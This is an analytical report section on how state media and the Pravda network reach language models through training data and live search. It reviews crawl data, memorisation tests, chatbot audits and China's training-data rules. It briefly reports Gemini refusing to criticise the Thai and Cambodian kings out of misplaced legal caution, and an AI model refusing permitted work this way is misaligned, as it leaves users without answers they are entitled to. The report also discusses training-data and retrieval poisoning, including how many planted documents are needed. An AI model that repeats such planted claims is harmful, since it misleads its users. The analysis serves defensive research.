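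A model may also reflect the opinions of the people who write in a language, regardless of who controls their newspapers. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers about the war in Ukraine differ between languages in ways that resemble public opinion, votes at the United Nations and aid to Ukraine. Citizens who sincerely support their government would write favourably about it even without censorship. The Llama experiment gives this objection some support, since general Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable, though less than scripted news did. But state media can influence public opinion, and censorship removes dissenting opinions, so it may be impossible to completely separate the effects of public opinion from those of state control.

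Some favourable treatment of governments doesn't seem to come from state media. Osmonbekov (2026), in a *Fortune* article on censorship and American AI models, reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models. Although the testers were in Australia, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise the governments of countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned laws against doing so. In that model, at least, the refusals look like misplaced legal caution, which a developer could correct without changing the pretraining data.

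Democracies have dominant national narratives too, and most of their citizens may share a view of a past war or a disputed border. The sixth study doesn't rule out a slant toward such views, because its questions were about leaders, institutions and political systems. A free press publishes plenty of criticism on those subjects, which fits the lack of a pro-government gap in the freest countries. In the table of languages, state-funded outlets supply about as much of the text in Norwegian Nynorsk as in Turkmen, but only Turkmenistan, where the government controls the press, would be expected to have a pro-government gap. If Waight and colleagues are right, government control of the press matters much more than government funding.

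### How far the tilt is from an allegiance

The models in these studies described a government more favourably, but nobody tested whether they would act for it. The slant also weakens when the user changes language, but a model loyal to Beijing would have more reason to help it in English, the language in which many foreign officials would consult it. The models' favourable descriptions of Russia and North Korea in Chinese suggest that they absorbed a general outlook from Chinese text rather than loyalty to one government.

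DeepSeek V4 Pro comes closer to showing an allegiance, because it favours China in both languages. But its developer is subject to Chinese regulation, so its behaviour doesn't show what web text can do by itself. Describing China favourably also doesn't show that the model would act in China's interest.

### What governments could gain

Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, but their results give governments a reason to seek it. A chatbot presents the state's account without naming the state as its source, which may make people more likely to believe it. Authoritarian governments also have an advantage because they can coordinate what many outlets publish, and those outlets don't depend on subscriptions, so they can leave everything free to read and crawl. Independent publishers make their work less available for training when they put up paywalls, block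 crawlers or sue AI companies.

Governments have the most incentive to influence training data in languages with little text online. FineWeb-2 has only 166,000 pages in Uyghur, so state outlets reached their 17.8% share with about 30,000 pages. A government could publish that many in a few months. The people most affected would be speakers of the language, including those abroad, beyond the reach of its censors.

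In English, a government has to compete with far more text than in other languages, which is one reason to try covert methods such as the Pravda network. Open publishing can still give it a large advantage over a particular rival. English FineWeb contains 8.26 million pages from Russian state media, roughly 50 times the total of about 160,000 from Ukrainian state media. A developer could close the gap between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers it, but speakers of every language would then get any slant the English text had produced.

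## The Pravda network and what web crawls have collected from it

Russian state media mostly publish on well-known sites, which a developer can block. The Pravda network copies the same material onto dozens of lesser-known sites. Many researchers think its operators want AI models to absorb the copies. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, named this tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing text in bulk so that chatbots learn from it in training or find it when they search.

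### A network of copies

VIGINUM, the French government agency that watches for foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *PORTAL KOMBAT* (VIGINUM, 2024) describes 193 sites. 147 of the sites carried news for Russian and Ukrainian towns and regions, some since 2013. Another 41, for Russian speakers in Ukraine, appeared in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion. The other five began publishing in 2023 and targeted Western countries, including France, Germany and the United States. The present Pravda network grew from those five.

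The sites produced no original articles. Software copied posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, then translated them. One French article translated the name of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, as "the Column". The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, but in November 2023 they averaged only about 31,000 visits each.

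A story from February 2026 shows how the copying works. Radio Prima, a Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, published a short article claiming that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had described the front as catastrophic in a phone call with Belgium's prime minister. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, which probably never took place. On 3 February, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels spread the story in a total of 11 languages.

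### Fifteen million articles

The Pravda network kept operating despite publicity and sanctions. EDMO (2024), a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that the Pravda network had expanded in the EU within weeks of VIGINUM's report. In July 2025 the Council of the EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. VIGINUM had linked the company, which is based in Russian-occupied Crimea, to the sites.

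The most complete count comes from CheckFirst, a Finnish company that monitors the network. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, reports 15,046,455 articles on 88 sites in 47 languages as of 28 October 2026. The yearly totals imply these averages:

| Period | Articles | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to December 2024 | 3.0 million | 5,500 |
| 2025 | 6.8 million | 18,600 |
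| January to 28 October 2026 | 5.2 million | 17,300 |

The network therefore grew enormously up to 2025 but has published at a slightly lower rate since.

These figures contradict a widely repeated claim, found in *TildeOpen LLM* among other places, that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The number seems to come from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project's researchers counted the articles that ten of the network's 97 sites published over 48 hours in early 2025, then scaled the result up to the whole network and a full year. The 3.6 million is therefore an estimate based on the publishing rate in early 2025, not a count for 2024. The researchers warned that it was probably too low because the sample had missed some of the busiest sites, and CheckFirst's total for 2025 suggests they were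 right.

Counts of the sites also differ. DFRLab put the network at more than 150 sites and 80 languages in March 2026, well above CheckFirst's figures. Part of the difference may come from counting web addresses instead of distinct sites, since the American Sunlight Project found 182 addresses that led to only 97 sites.

### Were the sites built for machines?

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was most likely aimed at automated systems. Its strongest evidence was that the sites served people badly. They had no search function, their pictures and videos overlapped, and scrolling sometimes failed. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. RT's polished website shows that Russian propagandists know how to attract human readers, so the operators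 of these sites apparently had some other purpose.

The researchers also pointed to the number of near-identical pages, the techniques used to attract search engines, and the timing. The first Pravda domain dates from February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The timing is weak evidence, because the operators could have been extending a method they already used. VIGINUM found that the Pravda sites closely resembled the sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine, which began to appear in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

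The other signs fit an operation aimed at search engines about as well as one aimed at AI training. When VIGINUM tested the French site on Google in 2023, the site was not among the first results for broad searches such as "Russia War", but it came first for some narrow ones, including "leader palestine syndicate". Ranking well on subjects that few other pages cover would help the operators reach both people who use Google and chatbots that search the web, even if none of the text entered a model's weights.

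The American Sunlight Project considered two other motives involving human readers. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people and other publications find their claims, or to make a claim seem more believable by repeating it in many places. The researchers noted that all three motives could operate together. They wrote that the network "may" have been built to flood language models, but later accounts are often less careful. DFRLab calls the intention almost certain. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots, but it relies on an audit of chatbots' answers, which can't establish where the answers came from.

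Evidence of intent is stronger for other Russian propagandists. The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, who told a conference there that more diverse information has more influence on the training of future AI. His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but it isn't evidence of TigerWeb's plans.

Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, examined 73 leaked planning files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under Western sanctions for Kremlin-directed disinformation. According to one plan, aimed at Germany, 200,000 web pages already existed. Its monthly targets were to edit 100 articles and use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. A proposal for Armenia described a copy of Wikipedia with pro-Russian claims inserted into its most-read pages.

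Most of the files have no agency logo, but European officials and researchers thought they were genuine. Baker and Bengani used old internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. The files are therefore good evidence that a Russian contractor wanted to influence chatbots. They don't concern the Pravda network, however, and "train" may not have its technical meaning. An outsider can't make six companies retrain their models every month, so the target may have been to get chatbots to find and repeat the edited articles.

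No comparable document from TigerWeb has become public. It is reasonable to infer that the network's operators want to influence AI, but the case that they are targeting search engines and retrieval is at least as strong as the case that they are targeting pretraining.

### From 37 archived pages to 40,000

The network's pages can enter a corpus if crawlers save them, whatever its operators intended. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, DFRLab compared the English site's list of its pages with Common Crawl's records. Common Crawl's whole archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

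DFRLab attributes this partly to the site's setup, which allows crawlers in and gives them a directory of its pages, so they don't have to find each article by following links. Many ordinary sites do the same to help search engines. DFRLab also suggests that Common Crawl's software had begun to treat the site as more valuable. Links from other sites may have contributed. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found more links on news and university sites.

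The number is still small despite the thousandfold increase. Even if a single crawl of about two billion pages had collected all 40,000 articles, they would have been one page in 50,000. If all of them had then passed FineWeb's filters, they would have added about 0.5% to the 8.26 million English pages in FineWeb from Russian state media's own sites.

The count covers only the English site, which has published 2.4 million of the network's 15 million articles. DFRLab expects the effect to be greater in other languages, where there is less other text, but it didn't report how many of the network's non-English pages Common Crawl had saved.

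### Asking a model to finish an article

DFRLab used a text-completion test to find out whether propaganda from the archive had ended up in a model. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the article's own words, much as Waight and colleagues did with short phrases.

A successful completion is strong evidence that the model trained on the article or a copy of it. Suppose a model that had never seen the article had an even chance of guessing each next token. Its chance of getting 100 tokens right in a row would be

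0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 10³⁰

A model's failure to recite an article is much less informative, because models can recite only a small part of what they trained on. An article that appeared once in the training data could slightly change a model's weights even if the model can't repeat it.

The test worked on an RT article from January 2023 that promoted a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving probably explains this. That is plausible, but Meta removes duplicates before training, so some of those copies may never have reached the model. Other sites may also have reprinted the article.

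The test failed on Reliable Russian News, the Doppelgänger site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or Llama may have trained on many of them without seeing any one article often enough to memorise it. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, so its failure doesn't show that Doppelgänger had no influence on the model.

DFRLab couldn't run a useful test on the Pravda network itself. Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, when the network's Western sites were only six months old, and Common Crawl had saved almost nothing from the English site even by late 2024. The RT result shows that Russian propaganda can pass through a major developer's filters and leave a trace in a model, but it isn't evidence that any Pravda article has done so. DFRLab predicts that the archived articles will almost certainly skew future models.

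The test also can't show whether the model would call RT's story true if somebody asked, and DFRLab didn't report asking.

### A Chinese operation whose pages arrived empty

DFRLab also checked for material from Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Common Crawl had saved many of their pages, but the ones DFRLab examined contained no article text. The articles load through code that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, though other crawlers might.

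The same sites host paid press releases, which load without any code. In one, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary about the Iraq War just before President Biden's 2023 summit on democracy. Llama reproduced the release almost word for word. It also reproduced the phone numbers and addresses of companies linked to Glassbridge.

Llama may have learned the CGTN release from PR Newswire, a commercial press release service that also carried it. If so, an ordinary paid announcement did more to get Chinese state media into the model than a covert network did. DFRLab concludes that success often depends on chance, since an operation has to build pages that crawlers can read and then get them past each developer's filters.

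### Why 40,000 articles are not 160 times enough

The 40,000 archived articles outnumber the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment by 160 to 1. That comparison is misleading, even though more than 250 of the articles could survive filtering. If one in eighty survived, as with the web documents in the Olmo 3 corpus, 500 would remain. The true number could be higher, because many of the pages that the Olmo 3 filters discarded were not in English. It could also be lower, because the network publishes so many copies.

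Unlike those 250 documents, Pravda's articles have no trigger and cover whatever is in the news. On 30 January 2025, for example, the American Sunlight Project sampled 100 articles from the site aimed at the United States, and 20 were about an air accident in Washington. Articles about the war in Ukraine, the network's main subject, compete with an enormous amount of other reporting.

The number of articles that make the same claim matters more than the total. *Believe It or Not* found that implanting a false claim typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents. To match that, between 5% and 25% of the archived Pravda articles would have to repeat a single claim, and all of those repeating it would have to survive filtering.

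An invented event such as Zelenskyy's phone call has the advantage that few other pages contradict it. But if twenty sites carry the same short story, a developer who removes near-copies, as the Olmo 3 team did, might keep only one version per language, or at most 11. Mass copying is therefore a poor way to influence a carefully processed corpus, though it might work better on a developer who doesn't remove duplicates.

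The network's copying may affect training data most in languages that Russian state media don't serve well. If a TASS report is automatically translated into a language with little news online, the translation won't match any existing page, so a duplicate filter would keep it. No published audit has measured this effect.

A developer can keep out most of the network by blocking its domains, many of which share one main address. The TildeOpen developers did this and wrote in *TildeOpen LLM* that they knew of no earlier model trained with state propaganda filtered out. Blocking the domains would not remove the original reports from TASS or RT, or the Wikipedia passages that cite Pravda articles.

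## Whether chatbots repeat Pravda claims from training or from live search

The best-known evidence that the Pravda network influences AI is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. For each claim, its analysts asked a neutral question, asked a question that assumed the claim was true, and posed as someone trying to produce misinformation.

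Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Eight of the ten chatbots cited sources, and seven of those eight cited Pravda articles at least once. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's false stories.

The audit is much better evidence about search than about training data, but many people took its figures as proof that Pravda had contaminated the models' training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported the audit that way. A University of Passau page explains NewsGuard's findings about the French company Mistral by saying that more propaganda in the training data leads to more in the output.

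### What the citations show

A model can rarely produce the exact URL of a news article from its weights alone, so when a chatbot links to a particular Pravda story, it has almost certainly just found that story through live search.

The dates support live search as the source. In NewsGuard's audit, published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly burning an effigy of Donald Trump. No developer could have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in two weeks.

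NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", and attributed much of this to techniques for ranking well in search engines. The same report also explained how propaganda in training data changes what a model generates, which may be why so many readers concluded that chatbots had learned the claims in training.

The answers that did not link to Pravda are harder to interpret. The chatbots repeated a false claim 151 times, and at least 95 of those answers had no link to a Pravda story. Some of the 95 could have come from training, but two of the chatbots never cited anything, and others may have found the same claim on a different Russian site. A chatbot can also accept a false premise in a question. When NewsGuard asked why President Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network, six of the ten falsely accepted that he had. A model that had never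 come across the story might still have supplied a reason.

The 33% is also not the rate an ordinary user would see, because a third of the prompts were deliberate attempts to get misinformation, and NewsGuard's count of misinformation included answers that repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious.

### The data-void explanation

Less than seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported far lower figures. They put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used a Pravda link to support the claim. About a third of the other 30 treated Pravda's story as one side of conflicting reports.

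The researchers then checked which of the 13 prompts had led to Pravda. Three were about well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked, and these produced no Pravda citations. Five taken from NewsGuard's report produced 14 citations, and five that matched obscure details in Pravda stories produced 20. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed chatbots, they should cite its pages on all sorts of subjects. The chatbots cited them only in data voids, where a search would find little else.

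This is a good argument against the idea that Pravda has biased chatbots across the board. It is less useful for judging whether the network is trying to influence them, because a deliberate campaign would also fill gaps in coverage. Alyukov and colleagues answer that the network doesn't seem to be targeting gaps, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, but copying that broadly would still fill some of them.

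The study also reveals little about what the chatbots learned in training. It defines grooming partly as getting text into training data, but its main evidence is which pages the chatbots cited.

The study was small, as the researchers stress. The 416 answers came from 13 questions asked on a single day, and three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again, so repeating the questions added little information. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, and without it the 8% figure would have been close to zero.

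Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for using obscure ones designed to get around safety filters. Those choices probably account for part of the gap between 33% and 5%. The two teams also tested different chatbots and scored answers differently, and companies had had several weeks to respond to the bad publicity, so both figures could be accurate.

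NewsGuard accepts that data voids matter. Sadeghi (2025), the company's editor for AI and foreign influence, writes in *AI and Data Voids* that chatbots did well on heavily reported events such as the massacre in Bucha and badly on obscure ones. Sadeghi thinks propagandists exploit the voids on purpose, and this question of intent is the main disagreement between the two sides. Both agree that chatbots are weakest where there is little reliable coverage.

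### Later audits

In October 2025 the research group ISD published *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek using 300 queries about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the answers, but only two links in the whole test led to Pravda sites. Neutral queries brought up a Russian source 11% of the time, compared with 18% for biased queries and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. ISD said it had too little access to data to tell whether grooming was happening on a large scale.

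In ISD's results, questions about NATO and peace talks produced more Russian citations than questions about refugees. ISD suggests that data voids may explain such differences between subjects, but this doesn't fit these results well, because the world's press has covered NATO and the peace talks widely.

Language made little difference in ISD's test, but its five languages did not include Russian. The NATO centre's study of Latvia's election analysed 18,263 answers, and Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) gives its figures by language. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian.

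The 2026 audits cover much more than Pravda. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. It used ten claims about the news in general, so the figure can't show whether Pravda's influence had fallen since the March 2025 audit.

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in July about 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, without trying to get around safeguards. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines, which were counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones. Bad search results may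 have caused those failures, but the same pattern would appear if few reliable pages covered the claims.

Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 lurid claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. About 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claim, 16.6% treated it as legitimate or endorsed it, and 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) puts the number of answers at 3,000 and adds that Demos calls planting pages for chatbots to retrieve "RAG poisoning". OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers.

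### How to separate the causes

A chatbot that repeats a Pravda claim may have retrieved it, learned it in training, or accepted it because the question assumed it was true. Most audits count the false answers without separating these causes. Several tests can help separate them, but each has a weakness.

Citations are the easiest evidence to collect, but a link shows only that the search found a page, and the answer may not depend on it. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot correctly rejected a claim that Trump had ordered the closure of an American base in Greece, yet listed three Pravda articles among its sources. A missing link is even weaker evidence, because a model can search without citing anything. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations, so GDI's researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources the model had used.

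Turning search off is the most useful single test because it removes retrieval. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models this way, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. The institute asked 75 questions in three languages about 14 propaganda narratives. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers, and disinformation experts checked its scoring. Anthropic's models scored highest, and Mistral's were in the bottom third.

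Mistral's chatbot had also done badly in NewsGuard's tests. If a company's models do badly with and without search, bad search results can't be the whole explanation. But the Estonian test doesn't show that Mistral's models learned anything from Pravda. They may be easier to lead, since some of the questions were deliberately manipulative. As a control, testers can also ask about an equally plausible falsehood that they made up and never published. A model that accepts both the Pravda claim and the invented one is going along with the questions. A chatbot that doesn't repeat Pravda claims without search may still have learned them, since it may just be refusing to discuss recent news.

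A model can't have learned a story in pretraining if the story was invented after its cutoff, the date when its training data end. With search off, testers could compare similar falsehoods from before and after the cutoff. If the model accepted more of the earlier ones, it probably learned them in training. The 15 claims in NewsGuard's audit spanned nearly three years and would have suited such a comparison. Cutoffs are inexact, however, because a company may add newer text in post-training.

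Text completion, which DFRLab tried with an article from RT, would be a more direct test on a base model. But only a success would be very informative, and most leading companies don't release their base models.

Asking in several languages helps only when combined with the other tests. A Russian question may get a worse answer because the Russian training text is worse, as Waight and colleagues would explain it, or because the search returns Russian pages. If the gap between languages remains with search off, search isn't causing all of it.

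Comparing versions of a model has a similar problem, because companies change several things at once. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of false answers in NewsGuard's tests rose from 18% to 35% in a year. The rise could come from propaganda building up in the weights or from chatbots refusing less often. In 2024 most chatbots declined to discuss much of the news, and a chatbot that answers more questions will get more of them wrong. Testers should therefore compare versions with search off and count refusals separately.

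A model's weights also affect how it treats the pages it retrieves, which even a perfect separation of training from search would miss. In GDI's test, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral's model did so in 20%. The two models had found different pages, so the difference could come from the search, the weights or both. Giving both models the same pages would distinguish these explanations.

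### The Danish pilot who didn't exist

On 17 January 2025 Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Russian state media then circulated a story that the strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot training Ukrainians there. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Sadeghi reports that several chatbots, including those of Meta and the search company You.com, nevertheless repeated the story as fact.

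Sadeghi's article came out about five months after the attack, so live search is the most likely explanation for those answers. A tester could check whether a newer model had learned the story in training as follows.

1. Check the model's cutoff. If its training data end before 17 January 2025, pretraining can't be responsible, and the tester only has to choose between search and the question.
2. Ask with search on whether a Danish instructor named Jepp Hansen died in the attack. Repeat the question 100 times and save the pages that the chatbot cites.
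3. Turn search off and ask another 100 times.
4. With search still off, ask 100 times about a Norwegian instructor whom the tester has invented and nobody has written about.

The invented figures below show how many answers out of 100 might accept the story in each case.

| Cause | Hansen, search on | Hansen, search off | Invented Norwegian, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot retrieved the story | 40 | 3 | 3 |
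| The model goes along with the question | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| The model learned the story in training | 40 | 35 | 3 |

Real results would probably be messier, because training and search can both contribute. If the model accepted the Hansen story 20 times with search off and the Norwegian one three times, the tester could conclude that the model had learned something about Hansen in training and that search was adding to the problem.

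5. If the results look like the last row, give the same questions to an older version of the model whose training data end before the attack. It should treat Hansen and the Norwegian alike. If it accepts Hansen more often, something about the name makes the story sound plausible, and the control was a poor match.
6. Ask in Danish and Russian with search off, to find out whether the model accepts the story more readily in one language.
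7. If the base model is available, give it the openings of several articles about Hansen and see which ones it can finish.

Only the last step could connect the story to the Pravda network. The network copies other people's material, so a model that described Hansen as real might have learned about him from a Russian news agency, a Telegram post or a Pravda translation. But if the model reproduced a translation error that appears only in the Pravda version, it must have trained on that version or a copy of it.

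No published audit seems to have applied all these steps to a Pravda claim. Retrieval clearly explains the citations, and it is the most likely explanation for false answers about very recent events. Whether chatbots repeat older claims from training or from retrieval is still an open question.

### Why the cause matters

An operator can block a retrieved page immediately. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 answers with and without it. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes tests in which Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for material from RT and Sputnik, which are under EU sanctions. Most supplied it, but Meta AI refused, so a company can enforce such a restriction.

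Blocking a site doesn't necessarily remove the claim from a chatbot's answers. In GDI's comparison, 10 of the 34 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to support a conclusion. By May 2025, Sadeghi writes, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same stories from other Russian sites. An operator therefore also has to deal with the sources that Pravda copies, or give the model reliable pages about the claim.

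Blocking Pravda sites from search doesn't remove a claim the model learned in training, so the developer would have to train the model further to correct it. Search can partly offset such a claim, because the model may answer correctly if it retrieves a good fact-check. A downloaded copy run without search wouldn't have this safeguard.

### From search results to training data

A page that begins as a search result can end up in a later model's training data. The simplest way is for a training crawler to save it, since sites that allow search crawlers usually allow training crawlers too. The page's claims may also enter the data through other sites that quote it. Wikipedia articles have cited Pravda stories, and DFRLab was concerned that models could pick up the network's claims from there.

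A claim that a chatbot repeats from live search can later enter training data. Sadeghi reports that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbots' answers to make unsupported claims look credible. Suppose a chatbot retrieves the Hansen story and repeats it, and a Russian news site then reports that a Western AI has confirmed the pilot's death. A crawler may save that report, and a filter that blocks only the Pravda domains would not remove it. Some companies also train on users' conversations, so the chatbot's original answer could enter the training data more directly. Nobody has measured how often either happens.

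Corrections can enter training data in the same ways. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that training on fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false claims. A newer model might therefore recognize the name Jepp Hansen only because it was trained on articles explaining that he never existed.

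## Training text chosen by developers and governments

A developer decides which pages a model trains on, how many times, in what wording and in what order. The Pravda network's operators can publish as many articles as they like, but they can't control those choices. Governments can influence a developer's decisions by regulating developers or by supplying approved text.

### What a curator can do

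Curators can alter a corpus in ways that outsiders can't. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 articles in favour of the Kestrian dam and 3,000 against it, so 25% are favourable. A curator deletes half of the critical articles and includes six copies of each favourable one. The corpus now has 6,000 favourable copies and 1,500 critical ones, so 80% are favourable, and the curator hasn't written any new text. The curator could also have a language model rewrite the articles, or save the favourable ones for the end of training.

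The evidence is strongest for placing text late in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding about 500 million tokens at the end of training worked nearly as well as spreading eleven times as many throughout. Waight and colleagues also put their state-scripted articles last, but they didn't test adding them earlier.

There is also some direct evidence that removing text from pretraining data can change a model's behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models chose misaligned options less often when most discussion of AI was filtered out. But that filter removed a whole subject, whereas a censor would remove one side of it.

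Repetition helped Gu and colleagues' small models retain facts, but even heavy repetition didn't protect the planted brand preferences from fine-tuning.

There is only indirect evidence that a model used to rewrite training text can pass on its opinions. Liu and colleagues found that small models picked up a teacher model's politics even when fine-tuned on its answers to mathematics problems. A rewriting model might therefore pass on its opinions through text on any subject, but fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is very different from pretraining on a rewritten corpus.

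### China's rules on training text

China has published detailed rules on what pretraining and fine-tuning data may contain. Two state agencies, SAMR and SAC, set them out in the national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

Before collecting text from a source, a company must check a random sample, and it must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection, then filters what it keeps. The text passes an assessment only if at least 96% of a hand-checked sample is acceptable, along with at least 98% of a larger sample checked by software.

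The standard lists 29 kinds of unacceptable content. Developers elsewhere also try to remove many of them, such as pornography and private information. But the list includes content that harms the national image, undermines national unity or incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

The 5% rule can exclude far more than the offending pages, because a source can be an entire domain. If 6,000 of a foreign newspaper's 100,000 articles harmed China's image by the regulator's standards, a company would have to reject the whole newspaper, including its sport and science coverage. If only 4,000 did, the company could filter out those articles and use the rest.

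The standard requires a set of test questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system, image and history, so a company can't comply simply by making its model refuse to discuss politics. An earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), allowed a model to refuse at most 5% of a sample of such questions. It also directed companies to steer models towards "positive" content. A company therefore needs acceptable text on these subjects as well as a way to remove unacceptable text.

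China's draft regulation on human-like chatbots asked companies to use datasets that conform to core socialist values and embody traditional Chinese culture, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes this as building values into the data instead of relying only on filtering the output. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Their bans on output, listed in Latham & Watkins' *China introduces rules for AI companion*, cover violations of socialist core values and "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for challenges to its account of history.

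It isn't clear how strictly China enforces the data rules. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues that Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded, explains that a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The filing describes how the company vetted its datasets. But the standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies are competing so hard. Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu and DeepSeek all helped draft the standard.

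### Approved corpora

Chinese state bodies also supply training text. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus* records that a committee of the China Cyberspace Security Association released a corpus for large models on 20 December 2023. The corpus contained 50 billion tokens of officially approved text, according to The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens*.

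That is less than 1% of the Olmo 3 corpus, so it could supply only a small part of a modern model's pretraining text. But *Alignment Pretraining* found a strong effect from one hundredth as much text at the end of training. A company that wanted the approved text to influence its model could save it for late in training. Outsiders can't tell whether any company has done so.

Some state-backed text is not political. China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026) describes a scientific collection that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library and nearly 100 research institutions built for AI.

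Chinese models tend to follow official positions. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built from Chinese models, and found official framing in all of them. Versions that developers had modified to remove censorship still gave slanted answers. The study was qualitative and looked at finished models, so it can't show whether the slant came from the corpus or from post-training, which the same regulator oversees.

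### Sovereign models

Some governments want a "sovereign" model, one that they control and that suits their languages and values. Colville and colleagues quote Singapore's digital minister, who said that Western models trained mainly on English might not meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours. *CVC*, in which researchers in China present a large set of Chinese value rules for testing and aligning models, similarly argues that existing methods have a Western bias.

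A government that adapts someone else's model controls only part of the training text. China promotes its models abroad through partnerships, and Colville and colleagues report that most of the exported models have already been filed with the CAC or are fine-tuned versions of filed models. A country that fine-tunes one of these on its own text starts from a base model whose pretraining data was subject to Chinese rules. They also report that developers in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have adapted Chinese models in ways that censor human rights content or promote narrow definitions of rights.

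The TildeOpen team had more control because it chose the pretraining corpus itself. It also said openly that it filtered out state propaganda, so anyone who disagrees can challenge that decision.

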